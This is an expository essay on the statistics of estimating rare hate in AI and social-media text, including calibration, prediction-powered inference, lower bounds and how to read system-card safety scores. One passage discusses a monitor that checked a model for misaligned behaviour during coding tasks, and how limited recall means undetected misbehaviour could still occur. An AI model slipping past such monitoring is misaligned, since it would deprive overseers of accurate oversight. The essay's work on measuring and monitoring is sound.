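One approach is to ask how the labels arise. If people first hold an opinion and then write a review that expresses it, the class produces the text, and stable class distributions are plausible. If readers judge a finished text, the text determines the label. Wu and Resnick think much of social media fits this second description. Human labels on a model's outputs fit it too.

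The calibration curve can change even if readers always judge the same text the same way. Suppose half of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are profane jokes, of which 5% are hateful, and the other half are coded remarks, of which 55% are hateful. Overall, 30% of these outputs are hateful. If a new version of the model swears more and jokes come to make up 90% of the outputs with this score, only 10% are hateful, but the old curve still gives 30%.

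A more practical check is to apply both estimators with each of two independent detectors. The estimator whose results agree more closely across the detectors has the more plausible assumption. This isn't proof, since detectors often share the same mistakes.

The most direct test is to label a second sample from one of the new sets and see what stayed the same. When hate is rare, flagged outputs are a cheap place to start. If the running detector's flagged share falls from 0.80% to 0.32%, its precision should still be about 75% if the calibration curve is stable. If the class distributions are stable instead, precision should fall to about 38%. A hundred labelled flags would usually distinguish the two. A precision of 15% would fit neither assumption and would suggest that the false positive rate had risen. (The flags don't show whether recall has changed.)

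### Toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube

Wu and Resnick also used both estimators on real comments, with scores from Perspective. They measured toxicity, a much broader category than hate, and defined it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make readers leave a discussion. For each news story they took equal numbers of comments from the three platforms, so that a controversial story couldn't count for more on one platform than on another.

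Workers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, five to each comment. Wu and Resnick used the labels to calibrate each platform separately, then estimated toxicity for every week of 2022. Their estimates were 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter and 7.75% for Reddit.

Averaging Perspective's raw scores would have given much higher estimates of toxicity on all three platforms. Fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, though the toxic share at that score was higher on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Using a single calibration curve for all three would have underestimated toxicity on YouTube.

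The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did. Twitter's estimated toxicity in late 2022 was higher than Reddit's if the calibration curves were assumed to be stable, but lower if the class distributions were assumed to be stable. Reporting only one of these estimates with its confidence interval would have made the ranking look more certain than it was.

In May 2022, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick treated the updated version as a new detector and fitted new curves to the same labelled comments. The mixture model's estimates and the average raw scores dropped sharply at the changeover, but the calibrated averages changed only slightly. Toxicity probably didn't fall on all three platforms just when Google changed its software, so the small change in the calibrated averages is some evidence for stable calibration curves.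 The evidence is fairly weak, because an estimator that shrinks every change would look steadier even if its assumption were wrong.

### Multicalibration

In the example with jokes and coded remarks, the score was right on average but wrong for each kind of text. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration, originally to make predictions fair to different groups of people. The scores must be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. For hate detection, the groups could be long outputs, profane outputs, outputs in Spanish, or outputs about women.

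The blog post *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) places multicalibration between calibration on average, which can hide errors like those in the example, and calibration for every possible pattern of inputs, which is often impossible. A multicalibration algorithm typically starts with ordinary scores and looks for a group whose scores are too high or too low compared with the human labels. It adjusts those scores and repeats the search until no group's error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

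In the example, multicalibrated scores would be 0.05 for the jokes and 0.55 for the coded remarks. Their average would be 30% if the two were equally common and 10% if jokes made up 90% of the texts, both of which are correct. The scores stay accurate because the chance that a given kind of text is hateful stays the same when the mix of texts changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration can carry over to a new set of texts under such a shift.

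The Rogan–Gladen estimator can fail here because a new mix of texts changes the error rates. For example, Perspective had a far higher false positive rate on GPT-4's outputs than on GPT-3.5's because GPT-4's contained more profanity. Calibrating the scores separately for text with and without profanity might have removed much of that difference.

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to estimating prevalence. It proves that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate under covariate shift, and that ordinary calibration and standard quantification methods don't give this guarantee. In the paper's simulation, the standard methods became more biased as the new population became more different from the old one, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth.

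They then tested it on two kinds of real data. They used census survey data to estimate the share of people employed in different US states, and a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both tests. The political texts are closer to hate speech, since wording and topics differ between countries much as they can between two models' outputs. But neither test involved hate speech, which is far rarer than employment.

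Linder and colleagues caution that the calibration data should cover the main ways the new populations may differ. If the labelled outputs are all in English, they give no information about a model's Spanish answers. Multicalibration also doesn't help if people start to judge the same texts differently, for instance because the definition of hate has changed.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that finds the groups automatically and is used by hundreds of models in production. The gain may be small if a detector is already well calibrated. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* found that well-calibrated models tend to be fairly well multicalibrated without further work, and that ordinary calibration sometimes achieves the same thing.

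When hate is rare, the main obstacle is getting enough labels. If 1% of outputs are hateful, 10,000 random labels divided among 20 equally large groups give only about five hateful outputs per group, too few to distinguish a group whose scores are right from one whose scores are 50% too high. Labelling more high-scoring outputs helps, but it helps most in groups whose hate the detector already scores highly. Groups whose hateful outputs mostly get low scores need the most correction, but labellers will find the fewest hateful examples in them.

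## Adding human labels from the same outputs to the automatic estimate

The Rogan–Gladen estimator and the calibration methods carry something over from labelled outputs to new ones, either the detector's error rates or the meaning of a score. If people can label a random sample of the very outputs being measured, nothing has to carry over. The labels alone then give an unbiased estimate, and the detector's flags on the remaining outputs can make it more precise. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

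estimated prevalence = flagged share of all outputs + average of (label − flag) in the labelled sample

A person's label is 1 for a hateful output and 0 for a harmless one, and the detector's flag uses the same values. Label minus flag is therefore 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm, and 0 when the person and the detector agree.

In the running example, 2,000 random outputs contain 20 hateful ones on average. The detector catches 12 of them, misses 8 and raises about 4 false alarms. Misses outnumber false alarms by 4, which is 0.2% of the sample, so the estimate rises from 0.8% to 1.0%.

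The name "prediction-powered inference" dates from 2023, but survey statisticians already had the same formula for averages, which they called the "difference estimator" (Song, Kluger and colleagues, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

### Why low recall doesn't bias the estimate

For any detector, the number of misses minus the number of false alarms equals the number of hateful outputs minus the number of flagged ones. In the running example, both differences are 202. We can estimate this difference, as a share of all outputs, from a random sample labeled by people. Adding it to the flagged share lets us estimate the prevalence without knowing the detector's recall or false positive rate. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

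Suppose the detector's recall were 0.20 instead of 0.60. It would flag 0.4% of outputs, but the labelled sample would contain about 16 misses and 4 false alarms, so the correction would be 0.6 percentage points and the estimate would still be 1.0%. If the detector flagged nothing, the correction would be the hateful share of the labelled sample.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many possible samples, but a single estimate can still be off. Its typical error depends on how often the person and the detector disagree. The sample has about 12 disagreements, and the difference between misses and false alarms varies by about √12, or 3.5, from one sample to the next. Each sampled output represents 50, so the standard error is 173 hateful outputs, or 0.17 percentage points. With labels alone, the standard error depends on the 20 hateful outputs in the sample instead of the 12 disagreements,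 which gives the 0.22 points found earlier. Without the detector, it would take about 3,300 labels to reach the standard error that 2,000 labels give with it.

### When the flags do more harm than good

Adding the detector's flags makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone if the detector makes more false alarms than hits. This is because the error depends on misses plus false alarms with the flags, and on misses plus hits without them. When hate is rare, the detector therefore needs a precision above about 50%. The example detector meets this condition at a prevalence of 1%, but not at the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter.

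*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the flags an adjustable weight:

estimated prevalence = hateful share of the sample + weight × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the detector. Suppose that by chance the 2,000 labeled outputs include 24 hateful ones and 20 flagged ones. The labels alone give an estimate of 1.2%. But 1.0% of the sample is flagged, compared with 0.8% of all outputs, so hateful outputs are probably overrepresented in the sample. The original formula subtracts the full 0.2-point difference, which gives 1.0%. A weight of 0.75 subtracts 0.15 points, which gives 1.05%.

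The best weight for a yes-or-no detector is very nearly its precision minus the hateful share of unflagged outputs, as follows from a formula that Chen and colleagues derive. That is about 0.75 here, because each extra flagged output in the sample brings about 0.75 extra hateful ones. The table shows how much the weight matters at a prevalence of 1% with 2,000 random labels. The first three rows are thresholds of the bell-curve detector, and the last uses TweetHate's error rates from HateBench:

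| Detector | Recall | Precision | Standard error, weight 1 | Best weight | Standard error, best weight | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 3.50 | 0.36 | 94% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 33% |
| Threshold 2.88 (running example) | 0.60 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 45% |
| Threshold 2.00 | 0.87 | 28% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 24% |
| TweetHate | 0.81 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 6% |

With a weight of 1, TweetHate's flags would make the standard error almost three times as large as using the labels alone. With the best weight, the standard error is barely lower than with the labels alone.

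When hate is rare, the share of labels saved is close to recall times precision, so low recall limits the saving even if the detector never raises a false alarm. The detector in the running example has a recall of 0.60, so it could save at most 60% of the labels. The sample would still contain 8 misses, and only more labels can reduce the uncertainty about them.

The saving also shrinks as hate becomes rarer, because precision falls. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the example detector saves only 14% of the labels, and the standard error with 2,000 labels is 0.07 percentage points, about two thirds of the prevalence. Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate from a good sample, but that sample still has to include some hateful outputs.

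### Comparison with the Rogan–Gladen estimator

With 2,000 random labels from the same outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimator was less precise than the labels alone in the running example. Formulas from Chen and colleagues extend that comparison to prediction-powered inference:

| Method | Standard error with 2,000 labels, percentage points | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.20 points |
|---|---|---|
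| Rogan–Gladen | 0.25 | about 3,200 |
| Labels alone | 0.22 | about 2,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 0.17 | about 1,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.17 | about 1,400 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does badly here because it uses the human-labeled sample only to estimate the detector's error rates. It does not use the share of sampled outputs that people called hateful, which is the most direct evidence in the sample. For yes-or-no labels, no other standard method has a smaller error in large samples than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

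The gap is widest for weak detectors. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where the judge was right 60% of the time on both classes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from *PPI++*. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with a weight of 1, and 27 to 30 with the tuned weight.

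Those results are strong evidence against Rogan–Gladen, but not strong evidence for using the judges. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, from which the usual formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide without any judge. For half of the combinations of judge and chatbots, Youden's J was only 0.14, so the judge could add very little information.

### When the labels come from somewhere else

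The order reverses if the labelled outputs are not a random sample of the ones being measured. Suppose someone takes the labels from a test set that is half hateful. The running detector flags 30.1% of that set, so the average of label minus flag is 19.9 points, and the estimate for the running example becomes 20.7%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 1%, provided the detector's error rates are the same in both sets. (Fiedler shows that with labels from another set, the *PPI++* weight has to be 1 divided by J to avoid bias, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.)

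Reusing last month's labels is a more likely mistake. If the hateful share of outputs has since fallen from 1% to 0.2%, the detector flags 0.32% of the new outputs. Adding last month's correction of 0.2 percentage points gives an estimate of 0.52%, more than twice the true share.

Labels from the same outputs can still bias the estimate if hateful outputs are more likely to be labelled. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a label depended on the outcome, every method they tried was biased, including using the labels alone. This problem would arise if people labelled only the outputs that users had complained about.

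Some methods address milder mismatches. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) adapts the method to three forms of covariate shift, a change in the mix of texts. Like multicalibration, such methods can't help if people judge the same kind of text differently in the two sets.

The labelled sample must also be kept out of the detector's training data. Otherwise, the detector will make fewer mistakes on that sample than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues tested this with predictions of house prices from satellite images, and reusing the training data gave intervals that were too narrow. Anyone who has to use the same labels for both training and correction can split them into, for instance, five parts and score each part with a detector trained on the other four.

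### Labels drawn with unequal probability

The sample doesn't have to give every output the same chance of selection, as long as the chances are known and none is zero. Each disagreement then counts in inverse proportion to its chance:

estimated number of hateful outputs = number of flags + sum of (label − flag) ÷ chance of selection, over the labelled outputs

The earlier sample has 400 flagged and 1,600 unflagged outputs. The flagged part contains about 99 false alarms, each representing two in the full set, and the unflagged part contains about 6.5 misses, each representing 62. Subtracting the estimated false alarms from the detector's count and adding the estimated misses gives 798 − 198 + 400 = 1,000 hateful outputs.

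This is the stratified estimate from before, with the same standard error of 158 outputs. Every output in a stratum has the same flag, so the flags add no further information once we have stratified the sample by them. Reducing the error further requires scores that distinguish outputs within each stratum.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's stated confidence to choose which texts people label. The model labels every text and gives a probability that each label is right. As people label texts in batches, a second program estimates how the model's confidence relates to its errors. A text's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it, so people mostly label texts that the model is likely to get wrong. The final estimate also uses a tuned weight.

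In studies of politeness, stance on global warming and political bias, combining human labels with a model's labels reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. For one of the politeness questions, 100 human labels gave an estimate as precise as 130 would have without the model. When the texts for human labeling were instead chosen at random and the model's labels were given a weight of 1, 100 human labels were only as useful as 83 without the model.

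In the running example, the square-root rule would make a flagged output about eight times as likely to get a human label as an unflagged one. The danger, as in Pinterest's system, is that a few outputs get very large weights. Here, those would be hateful outputs that the model confidently classifies as harmless.

### Hate crimes in Swedish police reports

*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) tested several of these designs on Swedish police reports, where hate crimes are about as rare as hate is on Twitter. Police file about 1.5 million reports a year, and about 0.4% describe hate crimes. Officers flag reports that may involve a hate motive, and experts at the National Council for Crime Prevention read them. In 2022 the experts read about 4,800 flagged reports and confirmed 2,695 as hate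 crimes.

The official count therefore has few false alarms but leaves out every hate crime that officers didn't flag. *Classifying Hate* (Sargeant, Waldetoft and Magnusson, 2025) gives some reasons why officers miss them. Stockholm police, for instance, thought hate had to be a very clear motive and the only one, which is stricter than the legal guidance.

Waldetoft and colleagues trained a small language model on about 158,000 reports from earlier years, 49,351 of them confirmed hate crimes. On the flagged reports from 2022 that experts had judged, its F1 was 0.96. They estimated that it was only 0.80 on all reports from that year, where hate crimes are much rarer. They then used the model in three ways:

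- **Sampling by score:** as at Pinterest, a report's chance of selection is proportional to its score, here the model's probability that it describes a hate crime.
- **Stratified sampling:** people label one random sample of reports that the model calls hate crimes and another of the rest.
- **Stratified sampling with a difference estimator:** the same, but in the second group the estimate adds the model's probabilities for all reports to a correction from the labelled ones.

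Only the third is prediction-powered inference in the narrow sense, since the other two use the model just to decide what people read.

To see how these designs behave, they needed a crime whose true total was known. They chose incitement against an ethnic group, which Swedish law treats as a hate crime by definition, so its legal classification can serve as the label. The test set had 944 such cases among about 191,000 reports. With 500 labels per sample and 10,000 simulated samples, the standard errors were as follows:

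| Design | Standard error, cases |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 600 |
| Stratified, with difference estimator | 203 |
| Stratified | 116 |
| Sampling by score | 102 |

A simple random sample would need about 12,900 labels to match sampling by score. This gain is much larger than with the running detector, even though the model's F1 on this crime was only 0.68, close to the running detector's 0.67. The gain comes mainly from using the scores to choose what to label, instead of adding predictions to a random sample.

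Each design had a weakness. Sampling by score occasionally gave an estimate that was far too high, because the sample included a hateful output that had a tiny chance of selection. In the stratified design, many samples contained no hateful outputs from the group that the detector had classified as harmless, so the estimate included no misses. When a sample did contain one, the estimate rose sharply. The difference estimator avoided this problem but was less precise. Its weight was fixed at 1, so the detector's probabilities in that group may have added more noise than information. A tuned weight could have reduced that noise.

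The same differences appeared when they estimated the total number of hate crimes in 2022, with 200 labelled reports per design:

| Design | Estimated hate crimes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by score | 6,051 | 548 |
| Stratified | 4,618 | 263 |
| Stratified, with difference estimator | 6,193 | 1,220 |

The stratified sample contained 60 hate crimes among 100 reports that the model had called hate crimes and none among 100 that it had not. As Waldetoft and colleagues acknowledge, the standard error is too small because it was calculated as if the model had missed no hate crimes. It seems too small even for the reports the model called hate crimes, where 60 out of 100 implies a standard error of about 377.

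The first estimate implies that the police failed to flag between 2,260 and 4,452 hate crimes. This is plausible given another part of the study, in which the model classified 4,964 reports that the police hadn't flagged as hate crimes. The researchers checked 200 of these, and about half were hate crimes. That adds roughly 2,500 to the 2,695 confirmed cases, before counting any that both the police and the model missed. The official figure therefore probably covers only about half of the hate crimes in the reports. The number is less certain than the standard error suggests, because one of the researchers did the labelling instead of the council's experts.

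### Probabilities instead of flags

Because flags discard information, replacing them with probabilities can save more labels. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for the estimate to be unbiased, because the human labels correct them on average, but calibration affects precision. With the bell-curve detector at a prevalence of 1%, and the best weight in each case:

| What the estimate uses | Labels saved |
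|---|---|
| Flags at the threshold of 2.88 | 45% |
| Scores calibrated for a half-hateful set | 16% |
| The same scores, recalibrated for 1% hate | 53% |

The scores in the second row do worse than plain flags because they vary a lot among outputs that are nearly all harmless. A score of 0.5 in the half-hateful set corresponds to only a 1% probability of being hateful here, and no single weight can correct both that score and a score of 0.999.

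Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared probabilities with yes-or-no labels from three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. One of their datasets had 2,974 comments that people had labelled for hate speech. The task was to estimate how the shares of hate speech and other categories differed between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using human labels for 300 comments. The table gives the typical error in those differences, in percentage points. In the "learned" correction, a simple regression first learns from the human labels how to convert the model's answers:

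| Model | Direct correction, hard labels | Direct correction, probabilities | Learned correction, hard labels | Learned correction, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.99 | 5.78 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.67 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 5.62 | 4.81 | 4.78 |

Estimates from human labels alone had an error of 5.23 points. Adding the models' hard labels directly made the estimates worse for all three models, and using probabilities instead fixed this only for Sonnet 5. Learning the conversion first helped in every case, and probabilities then made little difference. At 150 labelled comments, they reduced the number of human labels needed by 5.7% with Sonnet 5, 1.5% with Qwen3-32B and about zero with Luna.

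Qwen3-32B's uncorrected hard labels had an error of only 3.26 points, the lowest of all. With 300 human labels, the correction added more noise than the bias it removed. More human labels would reduce that noise but not the bias of an uncorrected estimate, and without human labels nobody would have known that the bias was small. Keeping the probabilities is still sensible because it takes no extra labelling.

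### Many small subgroups

People often want separate estimates for many subgroups, such as outputs about different ethnic groups or in different languages, but have few labels for each. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a way to share information between subgroups. To estimate one subgroup, the method fits a calibration curve to the labels from all the others and applies it to the subgroup's scores. It then corrects the remaining error with the subgroup's own labels, so a curve that doesn't fit the subgroup makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

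They prove that recalibration improves on a tuned weight only if the relation between scores and labels is curved. The weight already does whatever rescaling or shifting the scores would do. A yes-or-no flag has only two values, so its relation to the labels can always be described by a straight line, and recalibrating it can't improve the estimate beyond what the weight achieves.

Their main test measured how chatbots' answers to election questions changed when users stated their race or party. Each of the 72 comparisons had 186 questions, 40 of them with human labels. GPT-5-mini rated all the answers, and sharing the calibration curve made the intervals narrower. The true values were unknown, so they checked accuracy in a second test, which treated GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini as the rater. Sharing gave the smallest errors in that test. Tuning the weight on so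 few labels made the intervals too narrow, because the same labels were used to choose the weight and to measure the remaining error. Fixing the weight at 1 reduced this problem.

Rare hate is much harder to measure. If 1% of a subgroup's outputs are hateful, a random sample of 40 contains no hateful output about two thirds of the time. Even with a perfect calibration curve for the bell-curve detector, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take about 500 labels in every subgroup.

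## When to report a lower bound, a range or an estimate

Many teams can't afford to label enough outputs for a good estimate. They may have had people read only the flagged outputs, or they may know the detector's recall only from someone else's test. They can still make a weaker claim about the amount of hate that is true, such as a lower bound or a range.

### The flagged share and the confirmed share

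The flagged share equals the hateful share multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so it is a lower bound only if precision exceeds recall on the outputs being measured. People sometimes report it as a lower bound without this condition, because every detector misses some hate. In the running example, the detector's precision exceeds its recall at a prevalence of 1% but not at 0.2%, where it flags 0.32% of outputs and "at least 0.32%" would be false. Mistral, one of the models that Kotte tested, flagged 75.2% of a set of tweets in which 43.0% were hateful.

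Checking whether precision exceeds recall requires some knowledge of recall. Anyone who knows recall well can estimate the prevalence and hardly needs the bound.

The confirmed share is a safer figure:

confirmed share = flagged share × precision = recall × prevalence

Since recall can't be more than 1, the confirmed share can't be more than the prevalence, however many false alarms the detector makes. The confirmed share is 0.60% when the prevalence is 1%, and 0.12% when the prevalence is 0.2%. For Mistral it is 40.8%, just under the true prevalence of 43.0%. The precision has to be measured on flagged outputs from the same set.

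Suppose people read a random 400 of the 798 flagged outputs and find that 301 are hateful. The lower bound then takes four steps:

1. The estimated precision is 301 ÷ 400, or 75.25%.
2. Its standard error is √(0.7525 × 0.2475 ÷ 400), or about 2.2 percentage points.
3. Going down 1.645 standard errors, which leaves a 5% risk of ending up too high, gives 71.7%.
4. Multiplying by the flagged share of 0.798% gives 0.57%.

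The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 0.57% of the outputs are hateful. This bound is slightly cautious for these 100,000 outputs. People have already read half of the flagged ones, and accounting for that raises the bound to 0.58%. If the claim is about future outputs of the same kind, the flagged share is also uncertain, and the bound falls to 0.56%. Reading all 798 flagged outputs would confirm 600 as hateful and give a lower bound of 0.60%, with no sampling error for this set.

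If people read only the 100 highest-scoring outputs, they can't assume that the same share of the other flagged outputs is hateful, because those are less likely to be. But they can still report a lower bound. If 95 of the 100 are hateful, then at least 0.095% of the full set of 100,000 outputs is hateful.

Labelling errors can push the lower bound above the true count, mainly when false alarms far outnumber hits. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a set of 100,000 outputs contains 50 hateful ones, and the detector in our running example makes 30 hits and about 200 false alarms. If annotators confirm all the hits and wrongly confirm 15% of the false alarms, they will report about 60 hateful outputs.

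The difference between the two shares was large in a study for the British regulator Ofcom. For *Hate of the Nation*, Davey, Miller and Guhl (2023) collected 3.1 million posts from August 2022 that contained at least one of 334 keywords linked to hate. They counted 422,681 as "plausibly hateful", nearly all of them with an automatic detector, and told readers to interpret this as "at least this many". But the detector's precision was 71% on Twitter, 63% on Facebook and Instagram, and 91% on 4chan. Multiplying each platform's count by the detector's precision there leaves about 305,000 posts.

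The larger figure may still be below the true total for the platforms, because the collection excluded hateful posts without a keyword. But the study's measurements directly support only the smaller figure. That figure counts a post if at least one reasonable reading of it is hateful, so it isn't a lower bound for a stricter definition.

### A range from uncertain recall

Dividing the confirmed share by recall gives the prevalence. If recall is between 0.4 and 0.8, a confirmed share of 0.60% means a prevalence between 0.75% and 1.5%. Including the sampling error from the 400 labels widens this range to 0.71% to 1.6%.

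The upper end depends heavily on the lowest recall that seems plausible:

| Assumed recall | Prevalence if the confirmed share is 0.60% |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60% |
| 0.8 | 0.75% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% |

Evaluators can also calculate how low recall would have to be to change a conclusion. If a company wants to know whether more than 2% of its model's outputs are hateful, the answer is yes only if recall is below 0.30. Judging whether recall is that low may be easier than estimating it exactly.

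A small test supports only a wide range for a detector's recall. If the detector catches 12 of 20 hateful outputs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The range should be wider still if those 20 outputs come from a different set than the one being measured, because the detector's error rates may differ between the two sets.

How much wider to make the range is a matter of judgment, but recall can vary a lot. Zephyr, another of the models in Kotte's study, missed 32% of hateful tweets but 73% of offensive ones in a second dataset. Using its recall for hateful tweets to correct a count of offensive ones would give only about 40% of the true number.

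Very small tests are nearly useless for measuring recall. Davey and colleagues labelled 200 posts from Facebook and Instagram and found one hateful post, which the detector had caught. That gives a recall of 1.0, but a detector with a true recall of 0.1 would also catch a single hateful post one time in ten. Davey and colleagues note that recall is hard to measure from so few cases.

A team that can label some unflagged outputs can report an estimate. Suppose people read 1,600 random unflagged outputs in the running example and find six hateful ones. That implies about 372 misses among all 99,202 unflagged outputs. Adding the 600 confirmed hits gives an estimated prevalence of 0.97%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. This interval is only a little narrower than the earlier range, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about recall.

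### Why lower bounds can't rank models

Lower bounds can rank two models in the wrong order if the detector's recall differs between them. Suppose 1.0% of model A's outputs and 1.2% of model B's are hateful. The detector's recall is 0.8 on model A and 0.5 on model B, perhaps because model B expresses hate less explicitly. People check every flagged output and confirm hate in 0.80% of model A's outputs and 0.60% of model B's. Both figures are correct lower bounds, but model B's is lower even though more of its outputs are hateful.

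We can reliably rank two models by their confirmed shares only if the ratio between the shares is larger than any difference in recall could explain. Here the confirmed shares differ by a factor of 1.33 and the recalls by a factor of 1.6. If we know only that each model's recall is between 0.4 and 0.8, one confirmed share must be more than twice the other for the ranking to be reliable, even without sampling error.

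Ranking by lower bounds also rewards developers for using weak detectors. If a developer switches from a detector with a recall of 0.5 to one with a recall of 0.8, the confirmed share rises by 60% and the model appears worse, although it hasn't changed.

Differences in what researchers can collect have the same effect. Davey and colleagues flagged 394,753 posts on Twitter and 1,540 on Facebook, but they warn against comparing platforms. They had access to nearly all public posts on Twitter, while on Facebook they could collect only top-level posts from certain public pages, groups and verified profiles. The Facebook figure leaves out all comments, so it is weak evidence that Facebook has less hate than Twitter.

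### When the detector flags nothing

If a detector flags none of 1,000 random outputs, the upper limit for the flagged share, with 95% confidence, is three divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. The detector also misses some hate, so at a recall of 0.6 the upper limit for prevalence is 0.3% ÷ 0.6, or 0.5%. In general,

highest plausible prevalence ≈ 3 ÷ (number of outputs × recall)

False alarms don't weaken this limit, because they could only have added flags. But the limit depends heavily on recall, and rises to 0.75% if recall could be as low as 0.4. If nothing is known about recall, zero flags set no useful limit, since a detector that never flags anything would give the same result.

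With a recall of 0.6, it takes about 5,000 outputs without a flag to rule out a prevalence of 0.1%. It takes about 12,800 to rule out a prevalence of 39 per 100,000, which is the share of outputs that Williams and colleagues found were flagged for GPT-5.4 in ordinary use. These numbers assume that the outputs are independent. If the 1,000 outputs are five answers to each of 200 prompts, and answers to the same prompt are always alike, the upper limit on prevalence is 2.5% instead of 0.5%.

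A count of zero flags is much more informative when the report gives the sample size. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Sol worked on 50,319 internal coding tasks. A monitor checked for misaligned behaviour, not hate, and raised no flags at severity level 4. If the tasks are independent, the flagged share is at most about 6 per 100,000. If the monitor's recall were 0.6, the behaviour itself could occur in up to about 10 per 100,000 tasks of this kind.

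### Hate scores in system cards

System cards often report scores at or near 100% on tests of hateful output. The table shows what three cards state beside such scores. They are the ChatGPT agent card from OpenAI, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, which gives one combined score for 16 kinds of harm:

| Model | Share of responses graded safe | Prompts | Number of prompts | Grader's error rate |
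|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100% for hate | Requests for disallowed content | Not stated | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent, harder test | 92.6% for non-violent hate, 89.1% for threatening hate | Long conversations modelled on real use | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 99.9% for abuse, disinformation and hate together | Disallowed requests with a known jailbreak added | Not stated | Not stated |
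| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% without a system prompt, 99.53% on claude.ai, for all 16 areas | Clearly harmful requests in seven languages | Not stated | Not stated |

A perfect score is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If the ChatGPT agent test had 100 hate prompts, a perfect score would still be consistent with the grader flagging up to 3% of responses to such prompts. If it had 1,000, the limit would be 0.3%. The limits on the share of responses that are hateful are higher, because the grader misses some hateful responses.

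OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives some public evidence of how well its models recognise disallowed content. It reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner had an F1 of 82.8% on one public moderation dataset and 81.3% on another. The lowest recall consistent with an F1 score is F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which occurs when precision is perfect. The Safety Reasoner's recall was therefore at least 0.71 on the first dataset and 0.68 on the second. With a recall of 0.7, a perfect score on 1,000 prompts would still be consistent with up to 0.43% of responses being hateful. This is only a rough guide, because a different model may have graded the system-card tests, and the public datasets cover more than hate.

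Small differences between near-perfect scores mean little. On the jailbreak prompts, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.999 and o3 scored 0.995. If each model were tested on 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 would have one flagged response and o3 would have five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes its standard test as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes.

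The harder tests distinguish models better. On non-violent hate, ChatGPT agent scored 92.6% and o3 scored 84.0%. But the 7.4% of ChatGPT agent's responses that the grader flagged isn't necessarily a lower bound on the hateful share, even for those prompts, because some flags may be wrong. People would have to read the flagged responses and confirm them. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's researchers read some flagged responses in another category, sexual or exploitative content, and found that they broke the policy but were of low severity.

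The GPT-5 card also describes a check of a grader used to test factual accuracy. People independently judged claims that the grader had assessed, and agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader had usually been right to identify an error. A similar check of a hate-speech detector would be more useful if it gave recall and precision separately.

Anthropic gives margins of error of ±0.73 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and ±0.08 on claude.ai. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, they imply about 3,600 responses in the first test and 28,000 in the second. The margins don't cover grading mistakes. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative", and many of the flagged responses about illegal drugs discouraged drug use. Some of the 5.33% of responses that failed without a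 system prompt may therefore be false alarms under a less strict definition.

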